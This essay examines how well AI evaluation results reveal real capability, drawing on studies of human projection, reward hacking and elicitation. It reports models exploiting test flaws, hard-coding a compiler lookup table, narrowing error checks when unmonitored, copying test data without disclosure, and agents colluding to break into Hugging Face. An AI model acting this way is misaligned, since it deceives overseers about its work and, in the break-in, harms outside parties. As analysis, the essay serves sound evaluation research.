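The function $\Phi$ turns the gap between skill and difficulty into a probability, which is 50% when the two are equal. The number $\varepsilon$ allows for slips and lucky guesses. After each result, the model updates its estimate of $\theta$ by Bayes' rule. The model accounted for 89% of the variation in the participants' average predictions. The researchers also tried a simpler rule, the strictest form of the lower-bound inference, in which a success shows that the person's skill is *at least* as high as the problem's difficulty. This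 rule accounted for only 39%. The participants seem to have treated a success as stronger or weaker evidence about skill, rather than as a guarantee.

People didn't use all of the evidence, though. In a second study, solving a problem within 20 seconds was a slightly better sign of skill than solving it within 40, but people's predictions didn't reliably differ between the two.

A success on a hard problem is usually more informative than one on an easy problem. Suppose that a skilled person solves 95% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, and an unskilled person solves 80% and 10%. The likelihood ratio for a success on a hard problem is $0.60/0.10=6$. If we start with even odds, that success should make us 86% sure that the person is skilled. A success on an easy problem has a ratio of only about 1.2 and leaves us 54% sure. A failure is usually more informative on an easy problem. In this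 example, failing an easy problem lowers our confidence to 20%, while failing a hard one lowers it to 31%.

This reasoning depends on what we already know about people. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have repeatedly found that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Schools also teach skills in a fairly standard order, so someone who can do long division has almost certainly learned to subtract. These regularities let us infer much more from a person's success at a task than that they can do that task.

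Generalising from a person's performance on one arithmetic problem to another is much safer than generalising from a test to a job. Sackett, Demeke and colleagues (2023), in *Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance*, pooled 153 samples with 40,740 workers and found an average correlation of only 0.16 between general ability test scores and job performance, before statistical corrections.

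We also have some idea of how people cheat and how often they get lucky. A student in a supervised exam can't look up the answers, and she can't have memorised every published question. If she writes out a correct proof, she probably wasn't just lucky. Jacob and Levitt's method relied on this kind of knowledge. A child who gets the hard questions right and the easy ones wrong looks suspicious because children who work honestly seldom do that.

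### Judging models as if they were people

A language model can produce that pattern without cheating. It may also have seen a test question and its answer during training. So the background knowledge that supports our inferences about people may be wrong for models, but people can easily apply it to models without noticing.

The language used to describe programs encourages this inference. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021) revives the term "wishful mnemonic", which the computer scientist Drew McDermott coined in 1976 for describing programs in words normally used for human intelligence. When programs outscored people on certain question-answering tests, headlines said computers were getting better than humans at reading. A person with the same scores could probably read other things too, but many of the tests allowed programs to rely on statistical shortcuts like BERT's.

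Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, tested directly whether people judge models by human standards. They call the habit "human projection" and describe it with a formula:

$$\tilde\delta^{A}=\lambda\,\delta^{H}+(1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

Here $\delta^{H}$ is how difficult a task is for humans, $\delta^{A}$ is how difficult it is for the AI, and $\tilde\delta^{A}$ is how difficult an observer thinks it is for the AI. If $\lambda$ is 0, the observer correctly judges how difficult the task is for the AI. If $\lambda$ is 1, she assumes it is as difficult for the AI as it is for humans.

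The two economists collected 414 multiple-choice questions from international school mathematics tests. ChatGPT 3.5 got 82% of them right, compared with 67% for the average person. People's scores ranged from about 95% on the easiest tenth of the questions to 21% on the hardest. ChatGPT got roughly a fifth of the questions wrong at every level of difficulty, so knowing how hard people found a question was almost no help in predicting whether ChatGPT would miss it.

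Participants then predicted how likely ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, was to answer particular questions correctly. On average, they put ChatGPT's chance at 80%, which was almost exactly right. But they expected it to get about 90% of the easiest questions and 65% of the hardest. For each percentage point lower that humans scored on a question, predictions for ChatGPT fell by about 0.32 points, when they should hardly have fallen. Predictions for people fell by 0.65 points.

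The gentler slope for ChatGPT might mean that participants partly allowed for the difference between machines and people, or it might just reflect their higher opinion of ChatGPT. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the participants who were most optimistic about other people, the slope for people became much closer to the one for ChatGPT.

Participants also learned from ChatGPT's results as they would from a person's. Their confidence rose more after it succeeded on a question that humans find hard, and fell more after it failed one that humans find easy. To see why this can mislead, suppose a strong model gets 90% of questions right and a weak one 60%, however hard the questions are for humans. The table compares this case with the earlier example about people. The numbers are made up, and both columns start from even odds.

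| Observed result | Chance that a person is skilled | Chance that the model is the strong one |
|---|---|---|
| Success on a hard question | 86% | 60% |
| Success on an easy question | 54% | 60% |
| Failure on a hard question | 31% | 20% |
| Failure on an easy question | 20% | 20% |

Someone who applied the figures for people to this model would be far too impressed by a single success on a hard question.

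The seriousness of the mistake depends on the model. Dreyfuss and Raux tested two other systems in August 2023. GPT-4 was right so often that a question's difficulty for humans could make little difference to its accuracy, but Google's Bard did noticeably worse on questions that people find hard. Projection was therefore less misleading for Bard than for ChatGPT. All three systems are now old, and Dreyfuss and Raux don't present the scores as a guide to the best models. They claim that people rely on human difficulty whether or not it predicts what a model will do. This can be a reasonable first guess for someone who knows little about the model, but it becomes a problem when they don't revise it in response to evidence about the model.

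To find out whether experience would stop people from projecting human difficulty onto AI, Dreyfuss and Raux had 117 people delegate a series of 60 mathematics questions, each to a human or an AI. Humans got 78% of the easier set and 23% of the harder set right, while the AI got 66% of each. The best policy was therefore to use humans for the easier questions and the AI for the harder ones. Their theory predicts that someone who projects human difficulty onto AI will never settle on that policy, because she sees the AI beat humans on hard questions, concludes that it is more able, and expects it to win on easy ones too.

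The participants did better than the theory predicts. When the AI had a name and appeared to type out its answers, 55% of them settled on the best policy and 34% gave all the questions to the AI. When the researchers presented the same AI as a plain "black box", these figures were 73% and 15%. So most people learned from experience, and more learned when the AI seemed less human. Giving everything to the AI would also lower accuracy only modestly, from 72% under the best policy to 66%, if the two sets are of equal size.

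Projection can make people underrate a system too. Dreyfuss and Raux showed about 900 current or expecting parents some real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. Some saw useless answers that a person might have given after misunderstanding the question. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, such an answer might explain where in the car to install it. Others saw equally useless answers that no person would give, such as advice on brands of baby food. Trust fell 75% more in the second group, and 39% of that group then chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of the first, although most of Dewey's answers were very useful. The groups also differed in how many people went on to use Dewey, but this result is much less certain because only about 15 people in one group and 6 in the other did so.

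*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) describes a related experiment with a newer model, GPT-4o. Participants predicted what the model would choose when acting on behalf of a human user. On average, their predictions were substantially closer to other participants' choices than to GPT-4o's. The experiment concerns the model's choices rather than its success at tasks, so it doesn't replicate Dreyfuss and Raux's work. But it suggests that people's tendency to expect human behaviour from AI extends beyond mathematics questions and the models of 2023.

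## When incentives make success look greater than it is

Pressure on schools raised test scores more than it raised pupils' skill. Training can likewise raise an AI model's scores more than its skill, because it strengthens whatever the grader rewards. The people who sell a model, work alongside it or review its output also have reasons to make it look better than it is. In both cases, the record can include successes that never happened or that someone else did much to bring about.

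### How a score can teach the wrong thing

Suppose a developer lets a model attempt many programming tasks, keeps the attempts that pass the tests, and trains the model to produce more attempts like those. At first, 99% of the attempts are honest, and 20% of these pass. The other 1% exploit a flaw in the tests and always pass. Let $q$ be the share of attempts that use the flaw, $e$ the pass rate of those attempts, and $h$ the pass rate of honest ones. If training reproduces the mix of attempts that passed, each round multiplies the odds of using the flaw by $e/h$:

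$$\frac{q'}{1-q'}=\frac{q}{1-q}\times\frac{e}{h}$$

Here $e/h$ is 5, so over three rounds the share of attempts that use the flaw rises from 1% to about 5%, then 20%, then 56%. The pass rate rises from 21% to 65%, while the share of tasks the model really completes falls from about 20% to 9%. Anyone who sees only the pass rate will think the model has become three times as good.

The calculation holds the model's honest skill fixed, but real training improves that too. As $h$ approaches $e$, the advantage of the flaw disappears, so we should expect more reward hacking on tasks that a model can rarely do honestly. Training also can't strengthen the use of a flaw unless the model finds it at least occasionally.

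There is some direct evidence that training has this effect. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark by K. Thaman on which reinforcement learning raised the rate of exploits from 0.6% to 13.9%. The general pattern is known as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. In *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies of such problems in language models. They warn that several mechanisms can pull a score away from what it is supposed to measure, and that the gap alone doesn't show which mechanism caused it. A model whose work fails a stricter check may have exploited the first check, or may have made a mistake that the first check missed.

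### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it tried to estimate the *50% time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. As eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out, it isn't how long the model can keep running.

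To find the horizon, METR gives a model software tasks of many different lengths and fits a curve to the results:

$$P(\text{success})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log H-\log t)}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person would need for the task, $H$ is the horizon, and $\beta$ controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When $t$ equals $H$, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. For a strong model, the estimate of $H$ depends mostly on the longest tasks, because the model completes nearly all of the short ones. If it appears to complete nearly all of the long ones too, the data no longer show where the curve crosses 50%, and $H$ has to be extrapolated.

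METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol submitted work designed to reveal information about tests it wasn't supposed to see. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often with GPT-5.6 Sol than with any other public model it had tested on the same harness, so the horizon estimate depended mainly on how METR treated those attempts.

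| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, 11.3 hours puts GPT-5.6 roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, which is several months older. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of every other model.

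A smaller example shows why each method can go wrong. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if we leave out the four attempts. If somebody closed the loopholes and ran those four again, the model might solve anywhere from none to all of them, so its honest success rate could lie between 30% and 70%. If we leave them out, we assume the model would have done as well on them as on the other six, which is too generous if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

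METR doesn't regard any of its three figures as a robust measurement. Counting cheating as success gives a figure outside the range its tasks can reliably measure. Discarding those attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs to more than 11,000 hours. The lowest figure is a lower bound only if METR caught all the cheating, since any exploit it missed still counts as a success. METR adds that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

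METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied. The time-horizon test couldn't have supported the conclusion by itself.

The cheating was fairly easy to see. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would also catch worse behaviour. But METR warned that a future model with much less visible misbehaviour could be more worrying, since training might have taught it to avoid detection. A low rate of detected cheating is therefore good evidence of honest success only if the detector would have caught any cheating that occurred.

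### Programs that pass their tests and don't work

Researchers can avoid this difficulty by checking a model's work with tests it has never seen, without deciding whether it cheated. Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI did this with 30 programming projects, which ranged in size from a parser for a common data format (about 1,500 lines of code) to an operating system kernel (about 110,000 lines).

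For each project, the agents got a written specification and a set of visible tests, each of which checked one feature. They could run these tests as often as they liked while they worked. The researchers then ran hidden tests that combined the same features. In the database project, for example, one visible test joined two tables and another grouped rows, and a hidden test did both in a single query. The hidden tests added no new requirements, so a program that met the specification should have passed both sets. The researchers call the difference between the two pass rates the reward hacking gap:

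$$\Delta=s_{\text{visible}}-s_{\text{hidden}}$$

Every model could get a nearly perfect score on the visible tests, so those scores gave almost no information about which programs worked. The worst gap was 21 percentage points on projects of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on projects of over 25,000 lines. The 90th percentile of the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in size, although size explained only about a fifth of the variation. Weaker models had larger gaps, as we would expect from the training example.

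The most blatant case was a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. OpenAI's Codex agent wrote a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. Later in the same run, it used an existing compiler to work out the right outputs for the visible tests, stored them in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a program that looked up each test and returned the stored output. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept the lookup table because its visible score was higher.

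In this case, the final result earned credit from the grader but is no evidence that the agent can write a compiler. The grader also hid a real ability, since the discarded version shows that the agent can write a compiler that works some of the time.

Such deliberate exploits were rare. Most of the gap came from programs such as a database that passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. The agent had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces couldn't share information. Zhao and colleagues say this wasn't deliberate reward hacking, so their name for the gap uses the term more broadly than usual. Whether the behavior was deliberate makes little difference to a lower bound on capability, because the visible score is too high either way, but it matters more for fixing the problem. When the researchers added visible tests that combined features, the gap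 fell from 35 points to 9 on the database project but rose by 25 points on the C compiler.

Letting an agent work longer doesn't reliably close the gap between measured and real improvement either. In an earlier version of the research, agents had 100 steps to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The researchers timed each program by itself and as part of training a full AI model, but the agents could see only the first timing. Of the results, 73.8% were faster in isolation but brought no improvement in training. The success rate in isolation exceeded the rate in training by about 26 percentage points after ten steps and 58 after a hundred.

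### Shortcuts that a model could ignore

A model may cheat because the honest task is too hard for it. *BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) instead tested what agents do when honest work is possible but so is a shortcut. The researchers gave seven agents three kinds of prediction problem with made-up data and asked them to get the best possible score on a public test set. A hidden test set without the shortcut showed whether any improvement was real.

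In one problem, the records came from a number of sources, such as individual users or devices, and the agent had to predict a quantity $y$:

$$y=\beta^{\top}x+b_e+\text{noise}$$

The features $x$ predict part of $y$, and an honest method can learn that part. The term $b_e$ is a fixed amount for each source $e$, unrelated to the features. Since the same sources appear in the training data and the public test, an agent can look up the average for each source and score very well on the public test. The lookup fails on the hidden test because its sources are new. In another problem, the training data contained near-copies of the test records. In the third, the labels were coin flips, so the right answer was to report that nothing could predict them.

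Two language models judged the runs and on average classified 57.1% of them as reward hacking. The rate was 20.8% for Kimi K2.5, which often did no recorded experiments, and 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. It was 82.5% on the problem with repeated sources and 16.3% on the coin flips.

In half of the runs, the instructions included a rule against relying on such shortcuts. The average rate was 54.0% with the rule and 60.2% without it. Most of the difference came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell from 62.2% to 37.8%. DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate rose by about eight points.

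The figure without the rule is open to dispute. If the same customers will come back next month, using each customer's average is good practice, and the instructions without the rule didn't mention that the sources would change. The judges were also told to count ordinary optimisation as reward hacking if it came to depend on a misleading score, whether or not it looked deliberate. These objections are much weaker against the 54.0% figure with the rule, because the rule specifically warned about overlapping sources and duplicates. In most of their runs that both judges classified as reward hacking, six of the seven agents had also mentioned the shortcut in their notes or questioned the method, and submitted the result anyway.

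Neither figure estimates how often models cheat in ordinary work. The researchers planted the shortcuts, and they saw no clear cheating in an earlier, more tightly organised research project, even after they put the agents under pressure. The experiment does show that an agent may take a shortcut when it could have made honest progress, so a false success doesn't prove that the agent couldn't do the task honestly.

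### Work that only looks finished

Other experiments in 2026 tested what triggers this behaviour. In one, researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to make a web page draw its charts in under 150 milliseconds without changing how they looked. They told the model to submit the work only if it met the target, but the automatic check of speed and appearance was not working. In 2 runs out of 77, the model got under the limit by spoiling the charts, noted that nothing would catch this, and submitted the work. The researchers then restarted one of these runs many times from just before the decision. The cheating stopped when they added a message that the check was working again, but a message that it was still not working had little effect.

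The same model's behavior depended on who or what would inspect its work. When asked to get code through an error check, it left the existing errors unfixed in 69 of 100 runs, usually narrowing the check to skip them. It did this less often when the prompt said a senior engineer would inspect the result, but the improvement was smaller when the inspector was a simple pattern-matching script. These findings come from one model in a few artificial settings. If they hold more widely, a good record on carefully checked work is weaker evidence than it seems about work that nobody checks.

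An ordinary request can have the same result. In a small experiment, a user showed four models the test messages for a spam filter and asked for new examples to improve it. Qwen3-coder copied test messages into its examples in 15 runs out of 20, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 11. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 never did. The models disclosed the copying in only 2 of the 26 cases. A user who reran the test would probably have seen a better score and concluded that the filter had improved.

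### What people report and approve

The people who decide which of a model's results become public may benefit from the choice. METR was unusually open about the terms on which it published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the post, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of the review, which it understood to be about confidentiality. Readers still can't tell from published evaluations alone how many others were never published.

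Reviewers have a different incentive, which is to save time. Suppose a careful check of a patch takes $c$ minutes, the reviewer thinks the patch is bad with probability $q$, and a bad patch would later cost her $d$ minutes of her own time. If a careful check would catch every bad patch, skipping it saves her time whenever

$$q\,d<c$$

The check would take her 40 minutes. Skipping it carries a 10% chance of a bad patch and two hours of trouble later, an expected loss of 12 minutes, so she approves the patch after a quick look. Customers might lose far more, but she doesn't count that. If the next few months seem to go well, she may lower her estimate of $q$, the chance of a bad patch, to 2% and look even less carefully. The agent's acceptance rate then rises although the agent hasn't changed, and the better record gives her another reason not to check.

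Agents make this worse by producing so much code. Zhao and colleagues begin by observing that agents can now write more than any developer can meaningfully review, which leaves automated tests as the only real check.

### Who found the enzyme system?

Even when a result is genuine, the model may deserve only part of the credit. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude models had discovered an enzyme system in bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). The company called it ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. Reverse transcriptases copy RNA into DNA. The system shares some features with CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

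Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* reports that Anthropic's biologists asked Claude to search a huge database of DNA sequences for interesting new examples of these enzymes. About 950 agents worked for 21 hours and picked out 3,500 candidates, of which 20 made the final list. One agent noticed a repeating pattern of DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme. Anthropic says that this kind of analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks or months, and that its scientists gave "only high-level direction".

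A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had been studying the system for four years. They hadn't published their findings, but they had used Claude regularly for three years and shared key results with it. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reports his worry that Anthropic had used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it didn't train Claude on any user transcripts, that its biology team had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system.

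Who found the pattern first doesn't matter for a claim about what Claude can do. If the agents found it without help from Mestre's work, they showed the same ability as if nobody had seen it before. Mestre similarly says that the important question is whether Claude reasoned its way to the result or was guided there, partly by his own research.

The close match between the two findings doesn't show whether Claude learned from Mestre's drafts. Mestre told CNN that the findings were essentially the same. But according to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says his group had analysed the same data, from a 2022 experiment, that Anthropic says its agents found. Two groups that study the same data may well notice the same pattern, so we would expect a match either way. Stronger evidence would be a mistake or an odd choice of words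 from the drafts that also appeared in the agents' logs. Anthropic could also repeat the search with a model that it trained before Mestre uploaded the drafts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* concludes that there is no established evidence that Anthropic used his work. Anthropic has an obvious interest in denying that it did, but its denial is specific enough for an outside auditor to check.

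If the denial is true, the agents contributed a lead. Anthropic accepts that earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claims credit for the pattern around it. Nobody yet knows what the system does or whether it can edit genes. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, cites a widely shared post in which a biologist argued that finding a strange cluster of genes is often the easy part, and that working out what it does is the real discovery. On this view, the announcement is evidence that 950 agents working together can at least find something worth investigating in genetic data, when people supply the request and the laboratory tests. It is hard to judge exactly how much of this ability is the agents' own, because the scientists didn't publish their prompts, and a prompt can contain a great deal of expert guidance.

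Anthropic said early results were worth sharing partly to demonstrate Claude's capabilities, according to Channel 24's *Лаборатория Anthropic совершила научный прорыв, что затмевает легендарную технологию CRISPR*, which draws on reporting by The Verge. The company was also preparing to sell shares to the public. The finding could still be true, but the public doesn't know how many other searches found nothing.

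An earlier project by the same company is easier to interpret. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two models designed small proteins to attach to particular targets. More than 20% of the designs worked across 15 targets, and the company reported the full range of success rates for individual targets, from 90% to zero. It also linked to the prompt and said that people did little beyond writing it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, two outside firms made and tested the proteins. Readers can therefore see the failures and inspect the main human contribution, and they don't have to rely on Anthropic's own testing. However, Anthropic chose the targets, and researchers had already studied most of them extensively, so the success rate might be lower on unfamiliar ones.

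### Software built with a great deal to copy

Software projects raise the same question about credit. One engineer directed about 50 agent workflows, or planned sequences of work by agents, to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code, in the programming language Rust without changing its behaviour. Very few people could rewrite that much code alone in a short time, so the models clearly did a lot of the work.

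The agents also had a lot to work from. The original program shows what the new one has to do in every situation, and running the two side by side reveals many mistakes. The engineers who wrote the original had already made most of the difficult design decisions. The port is therefore good evidence that agents can translate a large program under expert direction, to whatever standard the checks enforced, and much weaker evidence that they could have designed Bun. It is harder to separate the engineer's contribution from the models'. One could give the same workflows to someone who doesn't know the program, or give the agents the original code and a single instruction. If the result were nearly as good, the models would deserve more of the credit.

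Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 186,000 lines of code in a compiler that Zhao and colleagues examined. Descriptions of the project differ: Zhao and colleagues say that the model worked under continuous human supervision, while the builder's own account is titled *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*. The compiler passed every test in a well-known suite of more than 900 programs. On the researchers' own tests, it passed 97.8% of the visible ones and 83.3% of the hidden ones. It handled valid programs well but accepted many invalid ones that a compiler should reject. The suite used during development contained only valid programs, so neither the model nor its supervisor had any warning of this problem. The compiler was a real achievement, and the record supports a claim about compiling correct C code, but not the broader claim that the model and its supervisor had built a complete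 C compiler.

### Whether cheating is an achievement

One could reply that a model has to be clever to fool a good grader. When GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer from hidden source code, it didn't solve the assigned problem, but it did find and use a weakness in the test environment. That success supports a lower bound on the model's ability to exploit such weaknesses, which is a different capability from the one being tested. The error in METR's highest estimate is to count these successes as successes at the assigned work.

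The harder an exploit is to find, the more it shows about a model's capability. Looking up averages in BAITBENCH takes little skill, because the researchers put the shortcut where an agent would see it. Breaking out of a well-protected test environment takes much more. An evaluator using cheating as evidence of capability should therefore ask what share of comparable models or human experts could have found the same flaw.

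The strongest example comes from July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked, and that stealing the answers was secondary.

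The incident says very little about how well the agents could do the tasks OpenAI had set, but it is in one way better evidence of their ability to attack computer systems than the score OpenAI was trying to measure. The target was a real company with real defences, and the company itself disclosed the break-in, so there was no artificial grader to fool. Although the agents broke the evaluation's rules, they demonstrated some of the cybersecurity skill it was meant to measure. The break-in gives a lower bound on what a large group of agents can do together with the computing power OpenAI had given them. It doesn't show that one agent could have done the same, or how often a similar group would succeed.

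## When a model does less than it can

Ordinary faults in how people run a model, such as a missing tool or a low spending limit, can make it look less capable than it is, whereas cheating and careless review make it look more capable. Such faults may explain some of the coding agent's 60 failures. To learn what the model can do, an evaluator has to find and remove them, then see whether the model still fails.

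### Spurious and real failures

In 2024, METR published guidelines for doing this. The aim is to estimate the score that a model could reach with a moderate amount of extra effort, because its users, or people who steal it, may make that effort. METR sorts failures into three kinds:

- *Spurious failures* have little to do with the model's skill, and a small fix removes them on nearly every sort of task. For example, a fault in the agent software may cut off the end of the instructions.
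- *Real failures* have no obvious fix. The model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept, or struggle to use information from earlier in the task.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix on one task that may cause trouble on others. An agent that checks every step may run out of computing budget, but if it checks less it may make more mistakes elsewhere.

Some spurious failures come from a model's habits. Such a model tends to err in the same direction each time, and an attentive person can spot the errors without knowing the subject. For example, the coding agent's failures are probably spurious if it keeps stopping to ask for approval when nobody is there to give it. They are probably real when it confidently blames the wrong part of the program and only an experienced engineer can see why that part isn't at fault.

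METR recommends using two sets of tasks. On a practice set, the evaluator repairs spurious failures and tries to reduce the real ones by training the model or improving the harness. She then runs the model on a final set, where she still repairs spurious failures but leaves the real ones as they are. If she kept improving the harness until the model solved the final tasks, the score would partly measure her knowledge of those tasks.

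Some patterns in the scores suggest that obstacles remain. A model that often fails even easy tasks probably has a problem with its set-up, and a model whose scores on a single task swing between very low and very high may have one too. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on an older model to see whether it scores about as expected.

When a run fails for a spurious reason, the guidelines let the evaluator either fix the fault and run the task again or count the failed run as a success. Counting it as a success may be sensible for estimating danger, but it records a success that never happened. Only a rerun that succeeds supports a lower bound on what the model can do. METR had not tested whether its three kinds of failure behave as described, and called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

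### Prompts, tools and memory

A prompt can leave out something that the agent needs on every task, such as today's date or how its tools work. The agent may then claim that it can't use the internet, or do half the job and suggest that somebody else finish it. An evaluator can find these faults by reading the transcripts, and fix them by adding a general instruction. But a hint about a particular bug supplies part of the solution. METR therefore treats a failure as spurious if the agent lacked a generally useful fact, and as real if it lacked a task-specific hint.

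A tool failure can look like a lack of skill in the model. To check for this, the evaluator can compare what the tool returned with what a person would have seen, then repair the tool and repeat the run. Some repairs help with only one task. If a browsing tool misreads one website, for example, special code for that site won't help with any other task, so METR counts the fault as a tradeoff.

*Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) measures the effect of memory by removing it and leaving everything else unchanged. Its agent estimates a battery's physical properties over 15 rounds of trial and error. With the 32-billion-parameter version of the Qwen2.5 language model, the agent's average error was 3.33%. Without its record of earlier rounds, the error was 32.94%. The 7-billion-parameter version had an error of 30.08% even with the full harness, so someone who saw only the errors could easily mistake the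 larger model without memory for the smaller one. The comparison covers just eight cases of a narrow engineering task, but the gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 had a similar cause.

### Training on the format

A model that has learned only to continue text may have the ability to fix a bug and still fail, because it doesn't follow instructions or write its commands in the form the harness requires. Developers correct this with *post-training*, which is further training after the model has learned from a large body of text. An evaluator has reason to suspect too little post-training if a new model is noticeably worse than older ones at following instructions or using tools. She can then fine-tune the model on other tasks in the same format, or ask for a post-trained version.

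METR measured the effect in 2024 on 195 fairly easy tasks for agents, using models that are now several generations old. The raw version of GPT-4 succeeded on 5% of the tasks, while the version OpenAI released in June 2023 succeeded on 30% with the same simple harness. This gain is about as large as the one from replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in METR's best harness.

METR then tried to raise the success rate with better prompts, more tools, and a second model that picked the best of eight proposed actions at each step. The rate rose to 38%, a gain small enough to be due to chance. METR took this as tentative evidence that an agent is hard to improve much once its developer has trained it well for such work.

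The gaps in these figures may be too large, since METR spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model and had chosen some tasks because a similar agent could sometimes solve them. On the other hand, METR could fine-tune GPT-4 only through OpenAI's restricted service, and full access might have brought larger gains. Some of the gain from post-training may also have been new skill rather than skill the raw model already had.

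### How much a better harness brings

In later measurements, the gain from more elicitation ranges from almost nothing to a doubling of the score. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

In Starace's own experiment, five models ran with three harnesses on GAIA, a set of questions that require browsing, reading files and reasoning in several steps. The first harness was a simple loop in which the model acts, sees the result and acts again. The second had the model write a full plan before acting, and the third divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer. On the harder questions, the choice of harness changed Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy by 28 percentage points, but GPT-5.5's by only 6. Starace had predicted that the most capable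 models would depend least on the harness, but the Opus result contradicted this.

The 28-point gap leaves out runs that a software defect spoiled. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points, because the defect mostly affected the two more elaborate harnesses. An ordinary bug could have hidden half of the effect. The simple loop also had different web tools, so its lower score doesn't show that planning alone makes the difference.

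METR (2026) found a much smaller effect when it tested two popular products, Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic and OpenAI had built these coding harnesses for their own models, and many people expected them to beat METR's general-purpose ones. METR estimated time horizons with both kinds, then resampled its results many times to see how often each came out ahead. With Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the samples, so the two were about even. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's harness in only 14.5%. Giving Claude Code four times the computing budget barely changed its estimated time horizon.

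One explanation is that both products are mainly for people who check in during the work. In METR's tests no one did, and GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering more help to a user who wasn't there. The forum post *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that harnesses such as these brought much of the recent improvement in real work, and that METR's own harness is almost certainly worse. METR's comparison is better evidence than the post about work an agent does alone, but the post could still be right about work a person supervises, which METR didn't measure.

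The effect varies so much that an evaluator can't correct a score by adding a standard allowance for a poor harness. She has to try a different harness on the same model and tasks.

### Computing budget

Agents use tokens as they work, and many tests stop them after a fixed number. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, by AISI researchers, gave six models from 2025 and 2026 far more tokens than published tests usually allow and let each model submit many answers in a single run. The table gives the average gains in percentage points.

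| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Extended budget (tokens) | Gain from the extra budget | Gain from repeated submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 6.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 17.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 10.4 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 14.4 |
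| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 14.2 |

The two large gains from extra budget varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, where they solved harder tasks and solved them more reliably. A budget limit that made little difference to an older model can therefore make a newer one look much less capable than it is.

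An evaluator can check whether a token budget is too small by plotting the share of tasks solved against the tokens spent. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the model would probably solve more tasks with a larger budget. On TerminalBench, the success rates of all six models were still rising at 10 million tokens, so the small gain in the table is partly due to how little the researchers extended the budget.

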